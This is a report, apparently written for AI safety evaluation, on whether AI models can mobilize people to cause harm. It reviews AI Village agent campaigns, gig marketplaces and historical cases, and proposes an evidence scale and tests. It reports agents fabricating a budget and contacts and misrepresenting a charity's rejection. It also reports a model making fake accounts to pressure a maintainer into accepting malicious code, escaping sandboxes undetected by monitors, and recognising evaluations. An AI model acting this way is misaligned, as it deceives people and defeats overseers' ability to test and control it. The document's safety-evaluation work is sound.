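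In the spring of 2026, much more capable models raised only $510 for Doctors Without Borders, against a goal of $5,000 on their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*. The money came from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The agents built a 29-page website, two videos and two games, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, adds that the agents worried that donors would not trust an AI-run campaign. They put more effort into proving that the money was safe than into reaching potential donors.

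People also helped this campaign. Its most engaged supporter tested the games and web pages and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not do.

Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and AI agents had become less of a novelty. The two drives are not a controlled comparison because too much changed between them, but better models evidently don't attract more donors by themselves. The Village now costs about $10,000 a month to run, and the donations its agents raise fall far short of covering that.

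### The story in Dolores Park

For their next goal, the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's staff-written *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on June 18, 2025, to hear the story. AI Digest's AI-written summary, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, puts the number at about 25.

The agents wrote the story, made the slides, website and registration form, and advertised the event on Twitter. They were much worse at finding a venue. In 26 days, three of them sent a total of eight emails to venues. One venue cost $7,500, but the agents had no money. OpenAI's o3 had made up their budget. It also made up a list of 93 contacts, which the agents spent four days trying to recover, although several people told them it had never existed.

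The staff finally told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park. They also arranged for someone to livestream the event. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the facilitator, Larissa Schiavo, by asking for one on Twitter. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that she offered to help the day before the event and that Claude replied within 15 minutes, promising a step-by-step guide that never arrived. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes on what should happen next. When one part of the story made no sense, she told the agents, and they corrected the slides while everyone waited.

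Schiavo knew most of the audience, which included her fiancé, one of her bosses and other people interested in AI safety. She worked with an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. She says she was mainly curious, but she also thought an example of people cooperating in good faith with an AI agent on something harmless would be useful. Few people would help an agent for that reason, and it would not apply to a harmful request.

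The agents may also have motivated her by accident. Their plans listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and she admits that reading this flattered her.

### The park clean-up

In February 2026 the staff gave the agents a week to adopt a park and get it cleaned. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents used public records of litter complaints to choose two parks, Devoe Park in the Bronx and, again, Dolores Park. They prepared sign-up forms, safety instructions and a system for collecting photographs, and published articles on why parks get dirty. They also put out formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody replied.

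Thirteen people signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Dolores Park, and one said an article had caught their attention. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the Dolores Park clean-up. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* later lists the clean-up's calendar entry as canceled.

Two days before the Devoe Park clean-up, one of the agents noticed that their documents gave the address of a park three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files. The calendar invitation also had the wrong date, and email filters caught many of the confirmations.

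The project's most valuable recruit was Alice, a volunteer who found it online, offered to promote it on Tumblr and arranged to bring a group of four. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative and sent the agents photographs. This was the project's first documented clean-up. Alice did roughly what a line leader does for a union in Myanmar, but the agents had not looked for her or trained her.

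AI Digest does not seem to have published how many people came to the Devoe Park clean-up, and the AI-written summary ends the day before it. The event probably took place, because the agents later released a toolkit for organizing clean-ups that they describe as based on real experience at Devoe Park. The head count is the most important fact about the project for an inability argument, and a developer can't assume that ten people came.

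### The San Francisco showcase

In June 2026 the staff asked four agents, later joined by a fifth, to organize an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, another AI-written summary, reports that they planned an evening of demonstrations within a week, at a venue with room for about 150. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did.

The agents wrote the schedule and budget, prepared the printed materials, built web pages for the guests and rehearsed their lines. This time one of them caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Their planning had clearly improved since the story event, which took them a month and for which staff had to choose the park.

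They also had much more help. The staff assigned them an experienced event organizer from the start, again Schiavo. She offered a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and printing, tested the equipment, brought in two friends to help and ran the evening. AI Digest's newsletter helped publicize the event, and 37 people had accepted by the day after planning began.

The agents had trouble keeping up with a live audience. Claude Opus 4.8 was updating its notes when its first cue came, and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 went silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle.

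### Sign-ups and turnout

| Event | People who had signed up | People who came |
|---|---|---|
| Story, June 2025 | 8 (two days before) | 23 |
| Devoe Park, February 2026 | 10 (the day before) | No published count |
| Showcase, June 2026 | More than 70 | 15 |

About one in five of those who accepted came to the showcase, the same turnout rate assumed earlier for parallel conversations. Nearly three times as many people came to the story event as had registered two days before, probably because some were friends of the facilitator. At the showcase's rate, two people would have come to Devoe Park, though it could easily have been more with Alice's group there. The number of sign-ups is therefore a poor measure of how many people act, and it can be too high or too low.

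Fewer people came in 2026 than in 2025, although the agents were better at planning. Similarly, better models raised less money. The most likely explanation is that these projects, like the texting campaigns, depended mostly on access to people willing to respond.

The agents had little success with other requests to strangers. In September 2025 they needed 126 people to answer an online survey for an experiment and got 39, according to AI Digest. They then discovered that they had left out the differences between groups that the experiment was supposed to test. The following month they emailed more than 50 charities about a website for checking who qualifies for benefits. According to the AI-written summary, nobody responded, but Kozobarich describes a polite and probably automatic rejection from the charity Heifer International. The agents treated it as an endorsement, and by the end of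 the campaign they were telling other people that Heifer used their website to check more than 100 million people.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent with money could pay strangers instead of appealing to them. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website for this purpose, in February 2026. An agent can use software to search for a person by skill and location, or to post a task with a price and wait for applications, without a person clicking anything.

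Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, includes Liteplo's claim that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. But *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that when the site claimed 70,000 users, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

By comparison, very few tasks have been completed. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analyzed every task that was publicly visible on February 20.

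| RentAHuman on February 20, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, as the site reported | 539,000 |
| Applications for the listed tasks | 50,953 |
| Places for workers on those tasks | 12,049 |
| Tasks listed | 303 |
| Tasks posted through software | 99 |
| Tasks marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed tasks with at least one place filled | 2 |

The last figure is uncertain, because whoever posts a task can close it without recording a hire, and the site may have removed older tasks. Other evidence suggests that very little work took place. The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the site. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), the software company Artificial Studio's account of that investigation, says that every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The site charged $10 a month for verification, so 2,000 subscribers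 would produce the revenue Liteplo claimed, even if nobody completed an errand.

Would-be workers had similar experiences. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Landes mentions a $40 job collecting a parcel that drew 30 applicants but had not been done. Three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them told Die Zeit that they had contacted the bot themselves and made the arrangements on X, not on RentAHuman.

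It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. People write some of the requests, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. A person can also use the software channels, so the 99 tasks posted that way may not all have come from agents.

The typical task had 29 applicants, so the site had enough willing workers but too few serious employers. An agent with a real errand and the money to pay for it might have filled the job within hours, so these results don't show that agents are bad at hiring.

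Workers might not have known whom they were working for. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used the software channels. Some tasks were plainly abusive, such as opening accounts for someone else or impersonating them. Mehta and Deshkumar showed that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 tasks with only one false alarm, so a marketplace could catch crude attempts with little effort. A careful employer would be harder to catch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who tells an AI agent to find out where someone goes every day. The agent divides the job into small errands for different workers, and each errand looks harmless by itself.

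### Which way the results are biased

No human organizer has attempted any of these projects with the same means, which were mainly email and a few online accounts, with no way to speak by phone, so it is hard to say whether 13 sign-ups in a week is good or bad. Half of the British petitions described earlier never got a second signature, so many people might have done worse. Without a human comparison, a developer cannot claim that the agents organize worse than people, although its absence does not bias the estimate in either direction. Testers could make the comparison fairly cheaply by giving thirty people the same accounts and a week to recruit for a project in a park, and forbidding them to ask their friends.

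Because of publicity, the results overstate what a misaligned model could do in secret. Spectators gave much of the money in 2025, and AI Digest's newsletter advertised the showcase. A model hiding its activities could not attract people by being an interesting experiment. Donations fell by about three-quarters between the two charity drives, which gives a rough idea of how much an audience can matter. However, the closed chat and the agents' choice to advertise to other agents must account for some of the fall.

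Disclosing that the agents are AIs could bias the results in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began its 2026 appeal for Doctors Without Borders by saying it was one of a group of AI agents. Disclosures like this attracted people such as Schiavo, who wanted to see what AI agents would do, but probably put off people who just wanted a cleaner park. A model using a human name might therefore do better with the general public than the Village's agents did, but probably worse with AI enthusiasts.

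The causes were harmless, so the results overstate how many people would knowingly help with something dangerous. Volunteers who pick up litter don't risk prison, and people who hear about a clean-up have no reason to call the police. The bias is much smaller if the model hides its purpose and gives each person an errand that seems innocent, such as collecting a parcel. For errands like that, the agents' lack of money biases the results the other way, because a model that could pay people would not need them to care about its cause.

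The staff's restrictions also make the results understate AI agents' ability to recruit people. A misaligned model would not stop work after a few hours, drop its plan when the next week's goal arrived, or ask for permission to email strangers. Several of the agents were weak even for their time, and all are older than the best models of December 2026. Turnout did not improve, which suggests that a better model would not automatically draw a bigger crowd, but better models should at least stop searching for mailing lists that do not exist.

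Because of human help, the results overstate what the agents did alone. Without the staff, the story event might never have had a location, and without Schiavo, the showcase would have had no signed lease. As at Andon Market, though, a developer should subtract only the help that the agents did not recruit. By that rule, Schiavo's help counts toward the agents' ability in 2025, when they found her with a tweet, but not in 2026.

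These projects provide almost no evidence about retention. Most lasted a week or a month, and each ended with a single event or a total on a donation page. Schiavo came back a year later, but the staff had assigned her to the project. No published record shows whether anyone who signed up for Devoe Park picked up litter for the agents again.

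## What measured ability would defeat the claim that a model cannot mobilize people

A developer setting a danger threshold has to start by asking how many people the harm requires, what they would have to do and how long they would have to keep doing it. Thirteen sign-ups for a park clean-up, for example, would be worrying if the harm needed ten people but hardly relevant if it needed ten thousand.

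Leaders have used other people to do great damage or take power in roughly three ways, each of which takes a different kind of leadership. Some gathered a small secret group with rare skills, some turned an existing organization to a new purpose, and some built a mass movement.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the small secret group

The best-documented small group is the core of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga school and had about 35 followers in 1986. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000, of whom 390 had given up their families and possessions.

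According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but only about a dozen insiders, roughly one member in 800, personally carried out the crimes. Ordinary members helped, for example by staffing the cult's facilities, probably often without knowing what the work was for.

The insiders included six leaders with scientific or technical training, among them a physicist, a doctor and a chemist. Several had joined out of an interest in yoga or unexplained experiences, before the cult had any weapons program. The cult also had a department for finding new followers and tried to recruit soldiers, police officers and employees of technology companies, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Former members said it recruited about 100 current and former soldiers,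 while the Japanese military admitted to 20.

Danzig and colleagues found that keeping the weapons work among a few senior members protected the secret but cut the cult off from skills it needed. Even lax and intermittent police attention held the work back considerably. A group led by a model might face less of a trade-off between secrecy and skill, because it would not need to recruit and trust specialists whose knowledge the model could supply. A dozen insiders is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum for such a group, and it is based on only one cult.

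Asahara was also a terrible politician. In 1990 he and 24 other members ran for parliament in a campaign that cost about $7 million. All 25 lost, Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes in his district, and many of the members who had left the communes to campaign never came back. A developer who had measured his ability to win over the public would have rated him harmless. He was dangerous because he could keep a few people loyal while he changed what he asked of them. This ability is closest to that of organizers who turn followers into lieutenants. Directing the members who did not know the purpose took only ordinary management skill.

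### Coups and the existing organization

Coup plotters inside an army can succeed without recruiting the whole army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coup attempts, describes a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and end up on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do. Plotters succeed when they convince everyone that the outcome is already settled.

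If an officer would gain as much from backing the winner as they would lose from backing the loser, they will side with the plotters when the chance of success looks better than 50%. If all the officers have the same information, raising that estimate from 45% to 55% brings the whole army over to the plotters' side, even if nobody thinks any better of the plotters. The garment workers in Myanmar were more willing to stay for a survey when they heard that a leader was inviting almost everyone, and they may have reasoned in much the same way.

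People in high positions can change expectations more easily. Singh found that coup attempts by senior officers succeeded more often than attempts from the lower ranks. The closest reference group is therefore senior officers and top executives, though more because of their positions than their skill. A model would have to be given such a position, pretend to have one, or work through someone who holds one. A test of how many strangers it can recruit would not detect this danger. The developer also has to examine where companies and governments have given the model authority, and where people have become used to following its instructions without checking them.

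### The 3.5% figure and mass movements

The best-known estimate of how many people a mass movement needs comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth pointed out that none of these campaigns between 1900 and 2006 had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. At the rate of 144 people a day calculated earlier for parallel conversations, a model would need more than 200 years to reach that number, even if nobody left.

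In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth qualified the "3.5% rule" and identified two campaigns that failed despite passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Most successful campaigns never reached it. The rule describes past campaigns whose leaders were not aiming for any such number, so it does not show that getting 3.5% of a population into the streets causes success. A large turnout may partly be a sign that the government has already lost support.

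In an inability argument, the figure is mainly useful for showing how far a mass movement is from anything a model has organized. A mass movement is also an unlikely way to cause a catastrophe in secret, because millions of people have to know what they are joining and want to join. It would suit a model whose aim was already popular, such as staying in service when its users wanted to keep using it.

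| Way of using people | Who has to act | Closest reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Small secret group | About a dozen insiders, perhaps with hundreds of helpers who do not know the purpose | Organizers who develop lieutenants; ordinary managers for the helpers |
| Existing organization | A few people in high positions, and many who go along | Senior officers and top executives |
| Mass movement | Up to millions, openly | The most successful movement organizers |

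### Do willing groups already have leaders?

A skeptic could say that any group willing to do serious harm already has a human leader, so a model adds nothing until it leads better than that person. This is largely true of a malicious user who already runs a capable group. Such a user might want the model's technical knowledge but would have little use for a mediocre manager.

This argument is much less convincing for a misaligned model, which needs people to serve its own aim. No human is leading those people yet. Most of Aum's helpers were willing to work for a religion they believed in and were not looking for a chance to do harm. A model that found people willing to do chores for a cause would only have to lead them well enough to get the chores done, not outdo a rival leader.

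Existing leaders also do parts of the job badly or not at all. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund programs, but gave the decisions to people who were badly placed to judge the work. Even a good leader has limited time, so a model that leads somewhat worse could still direct the people the leader has no time for.

### Five grades of evidence

No developer or government institute seems to have published a scale for judging whether a model can mobilize people, so the five grades below are a proposal. Others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

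| Grade | What the model has shown it can do | Effect on the claim that it cannot mobilize people |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing below | Leaves it standing |
| 1 | Direct paid staff as well as a median manager | Narrows it by removing short jobs for a hired crew |
| 2 | Recruit strangers without pay or publicity | Narrows it by removing short jobs that need no money |
| 3 | Hold a group together for weeks against opposition | Narrows it to purposes that people would refuse if they knew them |
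| 4 | Do the same for a purpose the members do not know | Defeats it for groups of the size tested |
| 5 | Do all of this through many copies | Defeats it for large groups as well |

A model at grade 1 could get a few days' work out of people who need only a wage and clear instructions. The developer can still argue that the model could not build anything like Aum's inner circle, because hired strangers have no reason to keep a dangerous secret or to stay when the money runs out. But the developer can no longer claim that the model cannot mobilize people for a harm that a hired crew could carry out, unless there is separate evidence that the model could not get the money.

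At grade 2 the model no longer needs money. The grade excludes publicity because a model acting in secret could not use the curiosity that brought donors and guests to the AI Village. This ability is still limited, because twenty strangers who come only once can't do more than twenty people can finish in an afternoon.

Grade 3 is a much bigger step, because most serious plans take weeks or longer and meet resistance. Relatives object, rivals make better offers, and early failures discourage people. Once a model has kept a group together despite these problems, the developer can argue only that people would refuse to help with this particular harm. That may well be true, but it relies on the followers' consciences rather than on any limit to the model's ability to lead.

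Grade 4 removes that last argument, since people cannot refuse a purpose they do not know about. Aum's ordinary members show that this can happen on a large scale. But an untrained volunteer might miss the purpose of a task when a specialist would recognize it, so a result with untrained volunteers is weak evidence about a harm that needs several specialists. For such harms, the developer might still be able to claim that the model cannot mobilize people, provided the model cannot do the specialists' work itself.

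Grade 5 covers copies of a model working together. *Safety Cases* has developers assess what each part of a system could do alone and then what the parts could do together, and copies of one model need to be assessed the same way. A single copy at grade 4 that can hold a dozen people together is already enough for a small secret group. If a team of copies can do the same with a thousand people, the developer can no longer argue that a harm requires a larger group than the model can hold together. The number of copies can matter at lower grades too, because some harms consist of many small acts that need no lasting group.

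The grades are ordered by how much they weaken the claim, and models may not reach them in that order. A model could be good at recruiting volunteers and bad at supervising staff, so testers should report each grade separately. They should also report how many people took part and for how long, because "grade 3" could mean four people for three weeks or forty for a year.

### A test that could tell the grades apart

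Researchers could compare a model with human organizers by having both organize the same harmless project, such as a weekly clean-up. They would divide a city into 72 neighborhoods and randomly assign half to human organizers and half to copies of the model. Every organizer would get $500, the same accounts and eight weeks. The main measures would be how many people came to the first clean-up and how many were still coming by the last.

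Consent is the hardest part to arrange. Telling volunteers that their organizer is an AI would change how they respond, and hiding it would deceive them. The researchers could instead invite residents in advance to join a list of people willing to hear from local projects, and tell them that some organizers are people and some are AI. All organizers would communicate only in writing, and nobody would learn which kind they had until the end. People who join such a list are probably readier to volunteer than their neighbors, but this helps both kinds of organizer. Adding a few neighborhoods where human organizers can also knock on doors would show how much the restriction to writing hinders them.

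Each grade needs its own variation.

- For grade 1, every organizer also directs a paid crew for two afternoons.
- For grade 2, the researchers keep the project out of the news and forbid organizers to ask friends or colleagues.
- For grade 3, the researchers create some opposition in week five. They might withdraw permission for a site, start a rival project nearby and offer each volunteer $20 to stay at home.
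- For grade 4, volunteers agree at the start not to learn the full purpose until the end. Some photograph benches and others measure curbs, and together they produce a map for wheelchair users. The researchers ask them along the way what they think the project is for, and count those who guess or leave.
- For grade 5, ten copies with a shared memory, a lead copy and a written plan organize one group of 200, and ten people do the same with another.

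The human organizers' results show whether the task was possible. If nobody can get volunteers in a rainy November, a model's failure to do so doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The human organizers should include both ordinary residents and experienced organizers, since the difference between their results would also show how much skill matters.

Seventy-two neighborhoods is enough for a rough comparison. Suppose the number of people still coming in week eight has a standard deviation of 6 from group to group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 people between human and AI organizers, at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers need

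2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 4² ≈ 35.3

groups on each side, which rounds up to 36. The budgets would come to $36,000. Paying 36 human organizers $20 an hour for ten hours a week would add $57,600. Research staff, paid crews and the other variations would cost more, but none of this is much money for a company that trains frontier models.

Comparing averages does not settle whether a model is safe, though, because a model could try many times and needs only one group to succeed. Suppose the harm requires a dozen people for eight weeks, and none of the model's 36 groups keeps that many people for that long. The model could still have an 8% chance of success per attempt, since a model with that chance would fail all 36 times in about one test out of twenty. At 8%, ten more attempts would give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a chance above 1% with the same confidence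 would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

Testers can learn more from 36 groups by looking at how far the model fell short. If most of its groups had ten people left, a dozen is within reach. If none ever had more than two, the chance of success is much lower than 8%, although the exact figure depends on assumptions about rare results that 36 groups are too few to test.

### Would tests of persuasion and planning be enough?

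Developers already have tests of persuasion and planning that take hours instead of weeks. If leadership is only persuasion plus planning, they could use those tests and skip the clean-ups.

Even if that description of leadership were correct, small differences in a short test can become large ones over time. Suppose two organizers each start a weekly clean-up with twenty volunteers, and each week 90% of the first organizer's volunteers return, compared with 80% of the second's. At the second clean-up they have 18 and 16 people, a difference that a short test could easily miss. By the eighth they have about ten and four.

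The existing results also suggest that the ability to mobilize people is not simply the sum of separate skills such as persuasion and planning. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures. The AI Village's agents planned their second San Francisco event much better than their first, yet fewer people came. Asahara could not persuade voters but kept his inner circle.

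Short tests may still be useful. The researchers could give every organizer in the clean-up study a persuasion test and a planning test beforehand, then see how well the two scores predict who still has volunteers in week eight. If the scores predict this well for both people and models, developers could use the short tests for most models and run the long one only occasionally. Until someone does this, a low score on persuasion or planning is weak evidence that a model cannot lead.

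### How wide the margin has to be

A model can score low on the test and still be dangerous, because testers may not have brought out its full ability, a later version may be better, or it may have recognized the test and behaved differently. The safety margin has to cover all of these together. Suppose the danger threshold *L* is twelve people remaining after eight weeks, and a model's groups keep three. If better instructions would double that number and the next version would double it again, the model would reach twelve. The unmeasured ability *u* is then nine people, three times the measured ability, which leaves no safety margin.

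To estimate the effect of better instructions, a developer could have five separate teams each build the best organizer they can from the same model. If all five get similar results, a sixth team would probably not do much better. If one team's organizer keeps three times as many volunteers as the others, further attempts may well improve on it. Testing a single set-up can greatly underestimate a model's ability, as GPT-4.1's jump from 4% to 80% on the hidden-profile tasks showed.

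The margin should also account for coercion. Aum isolated its members, and Bleek notes that the insiders' shared crimes made it hard for them to leave. An ethical test cannot let a model threaten or isolate anyone, so it measures only how well the model retains people who are free to leave. A misaligned model might use both threats and isolation.

A fixed allowance for later versions is risky. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August risk assessment that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, in which case past progress would not show how much the next model will gain. It is safer to treat a result as applying to one model for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators withdraw approval if it does not. A new model should prompt a new leadership test, and so should giving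 an existing model better memory or a telephone line.

### Models that recognize tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks how easily a monitor, usually another AI model, can catch an agent doing something wrong by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

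A leadership test could underestimate a model that suspects it is being tested, because the model might try less hard. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The obvious way to detect such suspicion is to read a model's reasoning, but models now need to write less of it down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to.

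This does not mean that the models are deliberately failing tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of earlier AISI work, says that models could underperform deliberately when prompted to, but that there was no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. That was in January, before the current models came out. A model can also consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought, so the more relevant figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is 43%, the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which an AI judge linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

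A test with real volunteers could give a misleading result if the model thinks they are simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In a test with volunteers, such a model might make promises it would not make to real people, which could raise turnout, or it might not bother to answer them, which could lower it.

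Researchers could measure the effect by varying how much the clean-up project looks like a test. Half of the AI organizers would get instructions with obvious signs of an experiment, and half would get instructions that read like an ordinary customer's request. If the second group kept twice as many volunteers, the developer would know that recognizing the test lowers the score, and roughly by how much. If the results were equal, the model might be unaffected, or it might have recognized the test in both groups.

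A long test gives testers many more chances to notice deliberate failure than a ten-minute puzzle does, because an AI organizer would have to fail convincingly through eight weeks of messages. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models still struggle to keep a subject out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and that monitors caught nearly all of the most complex attempts to escape a restricted computer environment.

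Nobody can yet reliably measure all these sources of error, so a simple rule may work better than a calculation. To claim that a model lacks the ability in one grade, the developer should have to show that it also fails the grade below. Passing grade 4 defeats the general claim, so the developer should stop relying on that claim once a model passes grade 3. For short paid jobs, where passing grade 1 is enough to defeat the claim, the developer should have to show that the model also fails an easier task, such as getting clues out of three willing followers.

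### Where the models of 2025 and 2026 stand

Models are close to grade 1 and may have passed it. An AI interviewer matched or beat human recruiters, and GPT-5 helped groups of strangers make better decisions. Luna supervised its staff worse than a competent manager would, but it was running on an older model. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well the best current models manage people. Because the evidence is unclear, a developer should not claim that a current model is unable to direct a hired crew.

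The evidence for grade 2 is thinner. The AI Village's agents found volunteers without paying them, but they had publicity and human help, and there is no published head count for their park clean-up. These results show that agents can get a few sympathetic people to turn up once, but not whether they could mobilize people who have no interest in AI.

No one has tested grade 3. The campaign to keep GPT-4o lasted for months, but no model is known to have led it, and Luna's employees stayed for a wage. The lack of a successful case does not show that models can't hold volunteers together for two months, because none is known to have tried.

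In the one incident relevant to grade 4, Mythos 5 used its fake accounts to try to get a stranger to do something without the stranger knowing who was asking or why. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The attempt shows that a model may conceal its purpose without being told to, but it involved only one person, so it doesn't show that a model can lead a group that way.

For grade 5, copies of a model have held thousands of separate conversations and worked in teams on software, but no published experiment has had a team of copies lead a large group of people.

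On this scale, no model has publicly shown the ability that would defeat the claim. But the proposed rule also requires a developer to show that its model fails grade 3, and no developer has published such a result. This gap matters because a developer that cannot show inability would normally rely on monitoring instead, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives evidence that monitoring can fail. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.
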